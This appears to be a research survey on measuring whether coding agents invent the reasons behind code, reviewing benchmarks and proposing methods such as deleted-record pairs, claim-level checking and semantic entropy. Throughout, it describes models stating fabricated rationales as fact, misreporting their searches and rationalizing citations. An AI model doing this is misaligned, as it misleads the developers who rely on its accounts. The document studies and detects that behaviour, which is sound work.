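A model turned each accepted answer into a checklist for marking. One to four items cover the technical content and are worth nine points in total. The tenth point is for clarity and organization, and the judge can also withhold it for a severe hallucination. RubberDuckBench similarly uses rubrics to mark questions based on pull-request comments.

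One question concerns adk-python, a toolkit for building AI agents. A user got an error on Windows and asked for a setting to change where the program saves its logs. The maintainer said the error occurred because the program created a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut that needs special permission on Windows, and that it should copy the file instead. The checklist therefore includes identifying the permission problem. GPT-5.2 explained how to add the setting and met none of the checklist's four technical points. The cause of this error is a fact about how the software behaves, which can be tested on a Windows computer.

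Yang and colleagues ran 20 models in Claude Code. The best, GPT-5.2, earned 62.7% of the points, with 84.7% for clarity and 60.3% for technical content. It got full marks on 26% of the questions. The researchers reported scores by topic and programming language but not separately for "why" questions, so the results don't show whether reasons are harder to explain when people wrote the original answers.

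A checklist shows which facts an answer missed, but it is a weak test for invented reasons. Suppose an answer covers every technical point correctly and then adds that the team made the change after an outage. The accepted answer doesn't mention an outage, so no technical item covers the claim, and the agent can lose at most the single point for clarity.

A different weakness of overall scores is that a judge with only the reference answer often can't tell whether an additional claim is true. When the researchers marked the same answers with SWE-QA's method, the judge gave an answer by Claude Opus 4.5 50% in one run, where it treated one of the answer's claims as contradicting the reference, and 90% in another, where it treated the same claim as useful extra detail.

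The researchers also sorted answers that scored below 60% into five kinds of failure. Hallucination, which covers references to things that don't exist, such as a missing file, accounted for an average of 3.7% of the failures across three leading models. This figure doesn't measure how often models invent reasons, because an answer that names only real files but invents the reason for them would not fit the definition. It also excludes answers that scored 60% or more, where an invented reason might have earned points.

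### What high scores on design rationale could mean

In *DEEPREPOQA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a different agent on SWE-QA's questions and averaged marks from three LLM judges. Answers to "why" questions again scored well, and the researchers concluded that their system is particularly effective at understanding design rationale. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

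| Question type | SWE-QA, out of 100 | DeepRepoQA, same questions, out of 100 | SWE-QA-Pro, proprietary models, out of 50 | SWE-QA-Pro, open models, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 65.81 | 65.50 | 36.88 | 30.78 |
| Where | 66.76 | 66.47 | 39.97 | 33.35 |
| How | 69.13 | 68.79 | 38.08 | 31.86 |
| Why (all) | 69.77 | 68.35 | 36.78 | 32.07 |
| Why (design rationale only) | 71.48 | 70.13 | 38.46 | 34.57 |

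The similar results in the first two columns suggest that the high scores for design rationale aren't peculiar to one agent or one judge. Both tests used the same reference answers, so the similarity isn't evidence that those answers are true.

Lyu and colleagues describe "why" questions as significantly more challenging, particularly those about design rationale. Their scores only partly support this. Proprietary models did slightly worse on "why" questions than on any other type, but questions about performance pulled that average down. Of the 12 intentions, design rationale had the fourth-highest score for proprietary models and the highest for open models. With only 24 design rationale questions, the exact ranks could easily be due to chance. Still, these questions were not unusually difficult, even after the researchers filtered out those that models could answer without the code.

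One explanation for these scores is that models understand design. In Code-QA-Bench, access to the code raised the average score for "why" questions from 0.536 to 0.837, so the agents were doing more than offering generic reasons. Zhang and colleagues argue that code patterns are enough to answer even questions about design rationale. If a function tries a fast method and switches to a slower one after an error, the reason for the slower method is fairly clear. Names can also reveal intentions, as in their example of a function called `validate_email_format`. In cases like these, a careful reconstruction probably matches what the programmer had in mind. It may also be all that a developer needs to change the code safely.

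The argument is much weaker when several options would have worked equally well, as with the retry limit. A benchmark that asks only about fallbacks and defensive checks can show that agents explain these well, but not how they respond to a question like "why seven?"

The other explanation is that the agents' reconstructions match reference answers that are themselves reconstructions. In three of the four benchmarks, a language model drafted the reference answers from much the same material that the agents later read. Two models given the same code are likely to produce the same reason, whether or not it was the author's. This would explain why answers to "why" questions scored highest without the repository and improved least with the code. The answers can match even when different models wrote them. On the main set of Code-QA-Bench questions, with only the code available, DeepSeek-V4-Pro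 scored 0.892 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the reference answers, scored 0.891.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Once agents could read the code, "why" questions went from the easiest of the four types to the one with the lowest average score. They should have stayed the easiest if scoring well were mostly a matter of matching a plausible story. SWE-QA-Pro's drafts were also corrected, so its reference answers contain some facts that a model's first guess would miss.

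Models may also answer from memory. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from 2024 on questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. High scores often came from word-for-word copies of published answers, and scores fell on questions posted after the models' training data ended. In the SWE-QA test, the average score was 68.59 on the 12 well-known projects and 64.98 on three others that the researchers had added partly to reduce this problem. Models have improved a lot since 2024, but a remembered reason would still raise a score without showing that the model can work reasons out. The remembered reason could also be true, if the model had learned it from the project's own documentation.

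These explanations can all be right at once. An agent may understand the code well, propose the most sensible reason for it and still be wrong about why the author wrote it. The two main explanations predict different scores only on questions where the real reason is known and differs from the one the code suggests. None of the four benchmarks identifies such questions, and none keeps questions with no recorded reason and treats abstention as the correct answer.

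The published scores also don't distinguish an agent that writes "the author probably wanted two minutes of cover" from one that leaves out "probably". Both answers give the same reason, and these benchmarks' marking instructions don't include a check for whether an agent labels its guesses. An average of 71.48 for design rationale could therefore occur with a low fabrication rate or a very high one.

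## Building a question set in which some reasons are known to be missing

No published benchmark appears to contain questions that ask why code was written a certain way and have "nobody recorded the reason" as the correct answer. Researchers have carried out most of the steps needed to build one, but in separate studies and for other purposes.

### From a line of code to a labeled question

The builder starts by choosing places where the programmer could have done something else. *A Qualitative Study on the Implementation Design Decisions of Developers* (2023) defines an implementation design decision as selecting one specific way to implement a behavior when many others were possible. The retry limit from the earlier example fits this definition, but a corrected spelling mistake does not. To check a doubtful case, the builder can make the alternative change and run the project's tests.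 If they still pass, at least the tests don't require the original choice. No study seems to have picked questions for coding agents this way.

The builder then lists the records that count, before searching any. Sun and colleagues did this for their 63 commits. For example, they defined an issue as its title, description and every comment, and counted code comments only inside the classes and methods that a commit had changed. A set of why-questions needs a broader list, because the reason for a line may be in a README file or in a comment elsewhere in the project. The list must also cover everything the agent can open, or some of the "unrecorded" labels will be wrong.

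Sun and colleagues looked for issue and pull request numbers in commit messages, queried GitHub for discussions that mentioned each commit, and followed references from one discussion to another. This method misses issues that nobody linked to anything, though a keyword search for "retries" and "backup" would catch some of them. It also starts from a commit, whereas a developer asks about a line of code, so the builder has to trace the line back past any re-indentation to the commit that introduced the choice. Neither addition is difficult, but Sun and colleagues did not report using them.

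Two people should then label each item without seeing each other's answers. Sun and colleagues' annotators labeled sentences this way and agreed well but not perfectly. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a task closer to the one needed here. Two of its authors examined individual checks in the tests for coding tasks, and decided whether the task description or the repository determined what each check expected or left it open. They worked independently, without AI help and without seeing the verdict of an automated audit. Of 45 checks that the audit had flagged, both judged 33 to be open. An automated search for missing reasons would probably need similar human correction.

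This work is slow. *ContextBench* (2026), whose annotators marked the code relevant to a GitHub issue, reports about 40 minutes of expert effort per issue. At that pace, two people who each labeled the same 200 items would need about 267 hours combined. Sun and colleagues report a total of almost 80 minutes per commit, which gives nearly the same figure.

A model can help by trying to disprove the finished labels. In *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of historical bugs, an auditor model looks for errors in each entry and may remove the entry only if it can cite an accepted kind of evidence. For why-questions, the auditor would search for a stated reason and have to cite the sentence that contains it. A person can check such a citation in a minute or two. Nobody has reported using an auditor for this purpose, and its failure to find a reason would not prove that none exists.

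### Wording the questions and freezing the project

A question should not suggest its own answer. "Why does `MAX_RETRIES` equal 7?" is neutral. "Which outage led to seven retries?" assumes that an outage was the reason, and "Is there any recorded reason for seven?" suggests that the answer is no.

Reading-comprehension researchers have faced a similar problem. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) describe SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about paragraphs from articles. They paid people to write more than 50,000 questions that the paragraphs could not answer. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the treaty, and a careless reader will give the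 name of the act. The best system scored at least 15 points higher on questions that a program had made unanswerable, by swapping words or pairing a question with the wrong paragraph, than on the ones people wrote.

The same two rules work for code. A question about an unrecorded reason is a weak test unless something near the line looks like a reason, such as a linked pull request that explains why the code retries but not why it retries that many times.

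*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) applies the idea to models that search documents before answering. The researchers saved 2,642 pages of the wiki for the video game Minecraft as of March 31, 2025, and took the unanswerable questions from pages created later. The same model wrote both the answerable and the unanswerable questions through the same five steps. The researchers discarded questions with words such as "new" or "recently", which would have revealed that the subject was added later. They also compared three models as question writers and chose the one whose two kinds of question were hardest to tell apart by wording alone. These methods would also work for why-questions, where a builder could easily write longer, more detailed questions about documented code than about undocumented code.

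The tone of the questions also matters. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) found that models given impossible programming requests invented something 21 percentage points more often when the request read as routine work than when it read as a question. If the items with recorded reasons read like casual questions and the items without them read like tickets from a manager, the comparison would partly measure tone.

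Finally, the builder freezes the project. Zhang and colleagues pinned each of their repositories to one commit, and Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, packaged each series of coding tasks as an offline copy with fixed versions of the other software it needs. For questions about history, the copy must also include the commits, issues and pull requests up to the chosen date, and nothing later. Checking out an old version with Git is not enough, since later commits can remain in the project's Git folder. PROBE deliberately gives its auditor access to later history for checking labels, but the agent being tested should not have that access. *DevOps-Gym* (2026) reports isolating repository history from its agents to prevent such leaks.

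The copy has to be offline because deleted or later material usually remains public. *SGAnalog* (2026), a benchmark of circuit designs, points out that an agent with search tools can look up the original project during the test, no matter how recent it is. The benchmark puts such agents on a separate track.

### How a later record can overturn a label

An "unrecorded" label means that people found no reason in a particular set of records on a particular date, so it should name both the records and the date, as in "no reason found in the code, documentation, commits, issues or pull requests up to June 1, 2026." Someone may have explained the retry limit in a private chat channel. Sun and colleagues found no public chat channels for any of their five projects, but those projects may have had private ones.

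A reason can also enter the record years after the decision. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes maintaining a public repository and finding it hard to review other people's changes because "too much of that reasoning lived only in my head". Lumbroso therefore wrote down decisions that had never been recorded, including one to keep an option that deletes the swap file (disk space that a computer uses as extra memory) off by default. If a question set had correctly labeled the reason for that default "unrecorded", the label would have become wrong when Lumbroso published the note.

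The builder can also use reasons that were recorded late. If the frozen copy ends before the note appeared, the agent has no recorded answer to find, but the builder has the author's own explanation. DeclineCraft splits facts about the game by date in the same way, but no one seems to have done this with reasons behind code. A late explanation may be less reliable than one written at the time. When Lumbroso applied the same reasoning to a second option, a draft recommended switching it off, and a collaborator found that it had been off by default since 2022.

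### Four ways to obtain unrecorded items

Builders of the question set can look for code that nobody explained, delete an existing explanation, ask programmers about unexplained code they wrote, or plant arbitrary choices in a new project. The table compares these methods.

| Source of items | What the builder knows about the true reason | Clues the agent still has | How memorized public code can spoil the item |
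|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally undocumented code | Usually nothing | Everything the project really contains | A model may recall a reason from a text outside the search, and nobody can confirm it |
| Deleting a known record | The reason the author wrote down | Names, tests, replies and other texts that mention it | A model may recall the deleted text itself |
| Asking the authors | What the author remembers | Everything the project really contains | Small risk until someone publishes the replies |
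| Planting choices in a new project | Everything, including that there was no reason | Only what the builder leaves in | Little risk while the project stays private, though a model may guess by analogy |

**Naturally undocumented code** matches what developers face, and Sun and colleagues' sample suggests that it is plentiful. One commit in the sample, to the testing tool JUnit4, had no component of rationale because its author left the message empty and only added to-do notes to a file. Paixão and colleagues found missing reasons more often in commits without a pull request, so those are a sensible place to look, though that study covered instructions for agents and not ordinary code.

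These items are enough to calculate a fabrication rate, but not how often a guess would have been right, because the builder doesn't know the true reasons.

**Deleting a record** produces two versions of one item. In the intact version, pull request 212 explains that switching to the backup server can take two minutes. The other version omits that explanation but keeps the same question, code and other project records. If the agent cites the pull request in the first version and invents an outage in the second, the deletion very likely caused the difference. Running each version several times guards against ordinary variation between runs. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses such pairs for language puzzles, where each unsolvable puzzle lacks exactly one example that its solvable twin has. *AbstentionBench* (2025) similarly copies math and science problems and removes everything before the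 final question.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful precedent in coding. People took well-specified programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each, which the agent could recover only by asking. Each task then went through five or six rounds of human review. The researchers kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, which shows that the missing facts are hard to guess. At least one model also had to pass close to 90% of the time when it had all the information, which shows that the task is otherwise fair.

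Both checks can be adapted to why-questions. Agents should rarely produce the author's specific reason when the record is deleted, and at least one agent should find it when the record is restored. However, Trinh and colleagues removed requirements rather than historical reasons, and they could run tests to see whether an agent had worked around the gap, which isn't possible with why-questions.

Removing one sentence is rarely enough to delete a recorded reason. Ma, Koul and colleagues (2025), in *SpecAgent*, describe a flaw in benchmarks that delete a function and ask a model to write it again. Other files still call the function and tests still run it, so an agent can work out what it did. An explanation leaves similar traces. After the builder edits pull request 212, a reviewer's reply may still include "two minutes sounds right", and a test may still be named `test_survives_backup_switch`.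 When Zhang and colleagues stripped the documentation from their repositories, they left names and text strings in place. If such a trace states the reason, the item still counts as recorded. If it only hints at the reason, an agent can make a good inference and label it as one, and the builder should note the hint with the item.

The bigger problem is that agents may remember the projects. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents build software from specifications based on public GitHub projects, and measured what share of the 12-token stretches in the agents' code also appeared in the original (a token is roughly a word or symbol). For three Claude models, more than half matched on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks. Eight other models did not pass half on any task. An agent that remembers a project's code this closely may also remember its pull requests, although the study did not test that.

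New repositories reduce the risk but don't remove it. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 repositories created after the stated training cutoffs of three models and found strong signs of memorization in about 15% of them. New projects often reuse old code. DevOps-Gym screened projects by having models continue 20 snippets from each, and even the cleanest project showed 10% overlap, which the paper attributes to patterns common in public code.

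A more direct check is to ask the question without the repository, as Thakur and colleagues did in their "leakage audit". If a model names the two-minute switchover without seeing any files, it has either remembered the reason or guessed it, and the builder should set the item aside for that model. The audit needs a known reason to compare with, so it works for questions based on deleted records or authors' replies but not for those about naturally undocumented code.

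Deleted-record items also cover only decisions that somebody once thought worth explaining. Agents may behave differently on small choices that nobody discussed.

**Asking the developers** can supply the missing reason for real, undocumented code. For *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs*, Brito, Xavier and colleagues (2018) monitored 400 Java libraries for 116 days. When a developer made a change that might break other people's programs, the researchers emailed to ask why. They ignored commits more than a week old to improve their chances of a reply. They sent 102 emails and received 56 answers. Before each email, they checked the commit message for a reason, and they found reasons in only eight commits. They did not report searching issues or pull requests, so some of the other reasons may have been recorded there.

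*Changes from the Trenches* (2021) used a similar method on a larger scale, successfully emailing 1,364 developers. It showed each developer their own change and asked them to describe it and say why they had made it, "if possible".

That qualification is wise, because developers who have been away from a project may forget the purpose of individual lines (*Breaks and Code Quality*, 2023). Asking soon after the code is written helps, but that only covers recent code, and the lines that puzzle people are often old. An author who has forgotten may also make up a sensible reason, as an agent does. The survey should therefore offer "I don't remember" as an answer.

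Publishing the developers' replies makes the missing reasons public, so a builder who wants to reuse the items has to keep the replies private. For example, one developer told Brito and colleagues that he had removed a parameter from a function in Picasso, an image-downloading library, to simplify the function, since the program could get the same information in other ways. That reason is now in their paper, where an agent could find it through web search or a model could have learned it in training.

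**Planting choices in a new project** gives the builder the most control, and it is the only source that makes it certain that an unsupported historical reason is also false. The builder could draw a number between five and ten at random, write `MAX_RETRIES = 7`, and commit it with the message "update client". No outage or measurement led to that number, so any historical reason the agent states as fact is false.

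Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, built tasks this way to study missing facts rather than missing reasons. They invented software libraries and their rules, and linked files through random values that they could withhold in controlled amounts. They also replaced the names throughout a real library, so that a model's memory of the original was of little use.

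Answers also leaked easily in their experiments. Four earlier versions of the set-up had left answer keys, scripts or results from other trials where a model could read them, and the researchers excluded those runs. They had to hide the names of some tests because the names revealed the rules. Models can sometimes guess the answers even when the material is invented. In one made-up JavaScript library, the new names followed conventions from two other programming languages, and models often got a quarter of the requirements right by analogy.

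Planted projects can be unrealistic. A small repository with a month of generated history may not resemble a ten-year-old product, and an agent that recognizes a test may answer more cautiously than usual. Once the items are published, agents may also be able to answer them from memory, so some should stay private. Trinh and colleagues kept 100 of their 300 tasks private.

Naturally undocumented code should make up most of the set if the goal is to estimate how often agents invent reasons in ordinary work, because the other three sources change the project or depend on who replies. A smaller group of deleted-record pairs would show whether having a record affects agents' answers at all.

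### Items that an agent should answer

The set also needs questions with answers, because otherwise an agent that always abstains would score highest. Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated that a system that never answered would score 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0, where about half the test questions have no answer. The best system they tried scored 66.3, only 17.4 points higher.

Recorded items deal with part of the problem. The intact halves of the deleted-record pairs are already recorded items, and they match their partners almost exactly. A builder could also write questions from documented design decisions, such as the 30 that Karan et al. (2026) picked in *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* because they were clearly written and each belonged to a single commit. A builder would also want to confirm that the agent can find the record. In DeclineCraft, the standard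 search returned the needed passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so some wrong answers there reflect a failed search rather than poor judgment about what the model knew.

Code-derivable items catch an agent that has learned to assume the reason behind every "why" question is lost. "Why does the client stop after eight requests?" works well because the builder can confirm the answer by running the program. Answers that can't be checked this way, such as a model's account of why a function has two parts, are a poor choice because they may themselves be guesses.

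The controls should come from the same projects as the unrecorded items and resemble them in length and subject. Dasu and colleagues made each of their 91 solvable controls by changing as little as possible in an impossible request, for instance by replacing an invented software package with a real one that does the same job. They also gave each impossible request a one-sentence memo explaining why nobody could satisfy it. A memo for an unrecorded item would list where the annotators searched and the closest thing to a reason they found.

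### Questions with a false premise

Developers sometimes ask questions that assume something false or unrecorded. If a developer asks "Why does the client retry nine times?" when the limit is seven, the agent should point out the correct limit. A developer might also ask "Why did the team raise the limit after the March outage?" when the records mention no outage. The agent should then say that it found no mention of one, not that there was no outage, since a private chat might describe it.

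Thakur and colleagues used this distinction when labeling replies. They asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides in Minecraft. The wiki documented that item only after their cutoff. One model replied that the pages it had seen listed only other kinds of armor. Another answered that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore provide zero points. The researchers counted only the first reply as a correct abstention.

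False-premise questions belong in a separate group. They are leading by design, so mixing them with neutral questions would change the fabrication rate in a way no one could explain. The builder should also note whether the code contradicts the premise or the records don't mention it, because the correct answers differ.

### How many items, and how many wrong labels

Suppose an agent gives a fabricated rationale on 60 of 200 unrecorded items. The fabrication rate, p, is 30%. The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error, with n items, is:

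margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.064

The true rate for items like these is therefore probably between about 24% and 36%. Halving the margin would take 800 items, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but items from one project usually aren't. An agent that invents a reason for one line may do so for neighboring lines, whose commit messages are just as sparse. A standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of items per project and r is the correlation between items from the same project. With ten items from each of 20 projects and a correlation of 0.1, the margin grows from about 6 points to almost 9. Spreading the items over more projects narrows the margin more than adding items to the same ones. Thakur and colleagues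 allowed at most ten questions per wiki page, and Cuadron and Gupta calculated their margins by repository.

Wrong labels can inflate the measured fabrication rate. Suppose 20 of the 200 items have a recorded reason that the annotators missed, and the agent finds and correctly cites it every time. On the other 180 items, the agent fabricates a reason 54 times, a true rate of 30%. A marker who trusts the labels and counts every stated reason as fabricated will count 74 fabrications in 200 items and report a rate of 37%.

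That 7-point error is larger than the margin for 200 independent items, and a larger set with the same share of wrong labels would not reduce it. In general:

measured rate = (1 − e) × f + e × c

In this formula, e is the share of items that are mislabeled, f is the true fabrication rate on the correctly labeled items, and c is the share of mislabeled items for which the agent states the recorded reason. In the example, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37.

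The error is largest for the agent that searches best. A second agent with the same true rate might find only 10 of the 20 missed records and abstain on the rest. Its measured rate would be 32%, and it would look more honest than the first agent only because it searched less well.

An error rate of 10% is plausible. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of their "unanswerable" questions and found that seven had an answer, even though the question writers only had to read one paragraph. Thakur and colleagues reviewed all their unanswerable questions against the earlier wiki pages and found none with an answer there. But their collection was fixed and carefully indexed, while a software project's records are scattered over several systems.

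The builder can fix this by opening every record that an agent cites on an "unrecorded" item before counting the answer as fabricated. In the example, this would reveal all 20 mistakes. The builder would move those items to the recorded group and recalculate the rate as 54 out of 180, or 30%. Checking every agent's citations, and correcting the labels for all agents at once, would catch records that any single agent missed.

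## Telling an invented reason from a supported or inferred one

Even when every question is labelled correctly, a marker still has to classify the agent's answer. A two-sentence answer can contain a true description of the code, a guess and a claim about the past, so it is better to judge each part separately than to judge the answer as a whole. Nobody appears to have run the full procedure below on why-questions about code, though researchers have tested some of its steps on other kinds of text.

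### Checking one answer claim by claim

Suppose an agent is asked "why seven?" and answers, "The client sends at most eight requests. The team set the limit to seven in the commit 'update client', after an outage." The commit is real, and running blame on the line shows it.

The marker first splits the answer into claims that can each be true or false on their own. The second sentence makes two claims, that this commit set the limit and that an outage led to it. The marker then separates claims about behavior, which a test of the program can disprove, from claims about the author's reason, which only a record can support. They note whether the agent states each claim as fact or as a guess. Finally, they check every cited record for a sentence that states the reason.

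The table applies these steps to that answer and to claims from the earlier sample answers. The last row assumes that pull request 212 exists.

| Claim | Kind | Stated as | What the marker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client sends at most eight requests | Behavior | Fact | True in a test against a dead server |
| The commit "update client" set the limit to seven | Change | Fact | True, since the commit contains the line |
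| An outage led to the limit | Reason | Fact | Fabricated, since the commit mentions no outage |
| The author wanted about two minutes of cover | Reason | Guess | A labelled inference |
| The issues and pull requests give no reason | Search | Fact | True if the records contain none and the agent's log shows that it looked |
| The backup server can take two minutes to take over | Reason | Fact | Supported by pull request 212 |

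The citation makes the outage harder to catch, because a checker that only confirmed that the commit exists would let it through.

When an agent says it found no reason, that answer also needs checking. The agent may be right that no reason exists but misreport its search, for example by claiming to have checked an issue tracker it never opened.

Pull request 212 includes the two-minute figure but not the number seven. The record and some arithmetic together support the answer, because six retries would cover only 63 seconds and seven is the smallest limit that covers the switch.

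A record can also mention a related event without showing that it was the reason for the code. Suppose an issue reports an outage a week before the commit, but nothing connects the two. If the agent writes "after an outage", the timing is correct, but a reader will take the outage as the cause. The marker should look for a sentence in the record that links the outage to the limit. If there isn't one, the agent has presented its own inference as a recorded fact.

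Software might help with this search. Dhaouadi and colleagues used Linux kernel commit messages to train a tool that extracts rationale. A similar tool could pick out sentences that give a reason, but the marker would still have to decide whether that reason explains the number seven or only why the code retries at all.

Judging claims without checking the records leaves many of them undecided. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025), two annotators classified 804 commit messages generated by three small models, mainly by comparing them with the code change and the original message. They found hallucinations in 14% to 22% of the messages, depending on the model, and labeled another 6% to 16% "unsure", a category that includes reasons they could not verify from the code change. They could easily have labeled an invented reason "unsure"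 if it fitted the code, so the hallucination rates don't measure how often the models invented reasons.

### Why a plausible reason is not evidence

A coherent reason need not be the real one, as Wang argues about models that explain people's choices. A marker who judges a reason by whether it sounds right, to avoid searching old issues, could therefore accept an invented one. Wang recommends comparing the model with a weaker baseline, such as a narrator that is given only the outcome and writes a reason afterwards. If the baseline's reasons would pass the same test, passing is not evidence that the model has found the real reason. An agent reading undocumented code is in much the same position as that narrator, because it has only the seven and must infer the reason from it.

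Plausibility is also easy to raise. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued for right and wrong answers to commonsense questions, and people rated how plausible the answers were on a five-point scale. Reading an argument in favor of a wrong answer raised their average rating of it by almost half a point, although the arguments were not meant to add evidence. Language models' ratings rose by 0.8 to 1.0 points. The study didn't test explanations of code, and its models are older, but a well-told story about an outage could sway a marker in the same way.

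One reply is that people often infer intent from code correctly, as when a programmer explains why a function has a slower fallback. It would be odd to call that explanation an invention.

A related objection is that people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable too. Wang answers that psychologists treat such accounts as data that need checking. An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows why. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91% of these trials, and the explanations they then gave were similar in length and timing to those for real choices.

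This doesn't fully answer the reply, because explaining one's own choice differs from reading someone else's code. But code is still weak evidence of intent when other options would have worked just as well, as with the retry limit. A careful colleague would say "I think" before guessing, and an agent can do the same. The reply is therefore a good reason to value inferences that are labelled as guesses, but not to let agents drop the label.

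In a direct test, programmers and agents would guess the reasons for undocumented lines of code, and researchers would then ask the people who wrote those lines. If the guesses were nearly always right, stating them as fact would do less harm.

Karan et al. provide a little evidence on how much of a design decision models can recover from a code change. They gave four models the commit message and diff for each of 30 documented decisions and asked them to describe the decision. One researcher reviewed the 60 outputs of the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, and found that many said what had changed but not why. In one case, the developers of Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, moved a calculation because of a locking problem. The model listed the classes involved but didn't mention the problem. Showing the model examples of other decisions made its answers shorter but didn't fix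 the missing reasons. The study doesn't show how accurate the models' guesses would have been, because in these cases they left the reason out instead of inventing one.

### Repeated sampling

Other tests measure how much an agent's answers vary. The simplest is to ask "why seven?" in ten separate sessions. An agent that has read pull request 212 should give the same reason each time. One that is making reasons up might cite an outage four times, a copied default three times and a supplier's recommendation three times.

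Semantic entropy measures this variation. A program groups answers that have the same meaning and calculates:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The ten answers above have an entropy of 1.57 bits. If all ten gave an outage as the reason, the entropy would be zero, the same as for a reason the agent had read in a record.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four small models trivia and science questions, drew 15 extra samples per question, and separated the errors a model repeated every time from those that varied. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as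 many repeated ones, so semantic entropy may become less useful as models improve.

Asking a second model can help identify invented reasons. A larger model from another company repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one model kept repeating an error. The benefit may be smaller for reasons behind code, since two models that read the same retry loop could easily invent the same outage to explain it.

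Repeated sampling can also wrongly flag honest answers. An agent that labels its guesses as guesses may give a different one each time, so variation is evidence of an invented reason only if the agent states the reason as fact.

### Changing the code

Another test changes the value the agent is asked to explain. The tester makes copies of the project with the limit set to 3, 7 or 12, updates anything else that mentions the number, and asks the same question about each copy. Nobody on the project chose 3 or 12, so any historical reason the agent gives for those values is false. If the agent says with equal confidence that the team chose 3 to fail quickly, 7 after an outage and 12 because of a slow supplier, it is fitting its reasons to the numbers.

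The nearest evidence comes from a second experiment by Wu, which did not involve code. Fifteen models picked the better of two responses and explained why. Wu then calmly told each model that it had picked the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one response "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as clear and relevant when told that it had preferred that response.

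When the models' first replies contained only a choice and no explanation, four models accepted the false choice significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. This version is closer to undocumented code, where the agent can see a decision but no reasoning. The rates don't carry over to code, because these models were defending what they took to be their own choices.

A good answer should also change with the number. Three waits add up to 7 seconds, and twelve add up to 4,095, which is more than an hour. An agent could sensibly guess that three was meant to make the client fail quickly and say that twelve looks like a mistake. The tester should therefore check whether the agent labels its guesses as well as whether they differ. The test is also better evidence about the agent's habits than about its original answer, because an agent might invent reasons for three and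 twelve and still have a real source for seven.

An edit can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the edit's content. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to choose between candidates and say what fact was missing from a rejected candidate's profile, then added a sentence supplying that fact. In one group of three models, this moved the choice to that candidate more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did, but the result did not hold in a second group. The edit's location had the strongest effect. An irrelevant sentence changed more choices in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned.

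Editing the retry limit could also change the agent's answer just because the text is different. The tester should compare the edit's effect with that of an irrelevant edit nearby, such as a reworded log message, and also ask again about the unchanged code.

### Removing or restoring a record

The deleted-record pairs described earlier show whether an agent's answer depends on the record. The agent was using the record if it abstains once the explanation is deleted, but didn't need it if it confidently gives the same reason with and without the explanation.

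Asking the agent which record it used is a poor substitute for removing records and checking how its answer changes. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its decision most, then removed the documents one at a time. The model had named the right document for only 26% of 200 questions.

Restoring a record can make an agent look more careful than it is. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a small model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage about a Batman cartoon, and the model cited that passage instead, though the original was still available. Planting words this way changed the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three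 Wikipedia-based question sets and 3% on one based on web pages. An earlier study, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), planted statements in random documents and found that a much larger model cited them in 12% of cases.

An agent might therefore cite a restored pull request just because it contains the words "seven retries". A stronger test restores two versions of the pull request, one that mentions the backup server and one in which a supplier asks for seven retries. The agent's reason should change to match the version it has.

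Khan and Bhuyan also show why comparing against the unedited version matters. In one variant of their test, the model cited the altered passages 79% to 90% of the time. But it had already cited every one of those passages for another sentence before the researchers changed anything, so the planted words had not caused those citations.

The test also depends on what remains after the explanation is deleted. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, grouped unanswerable questions by the documents that six models had found. The models abstained on 89% to 99% of questions when the documents contained only evidence that there was no answer, but on 16% to 20% when they contained only apparent evidence for an answer. The groups of questions may have differed in other ways, but replacing the explanation with "no reason given" probably makes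 the question too easy.

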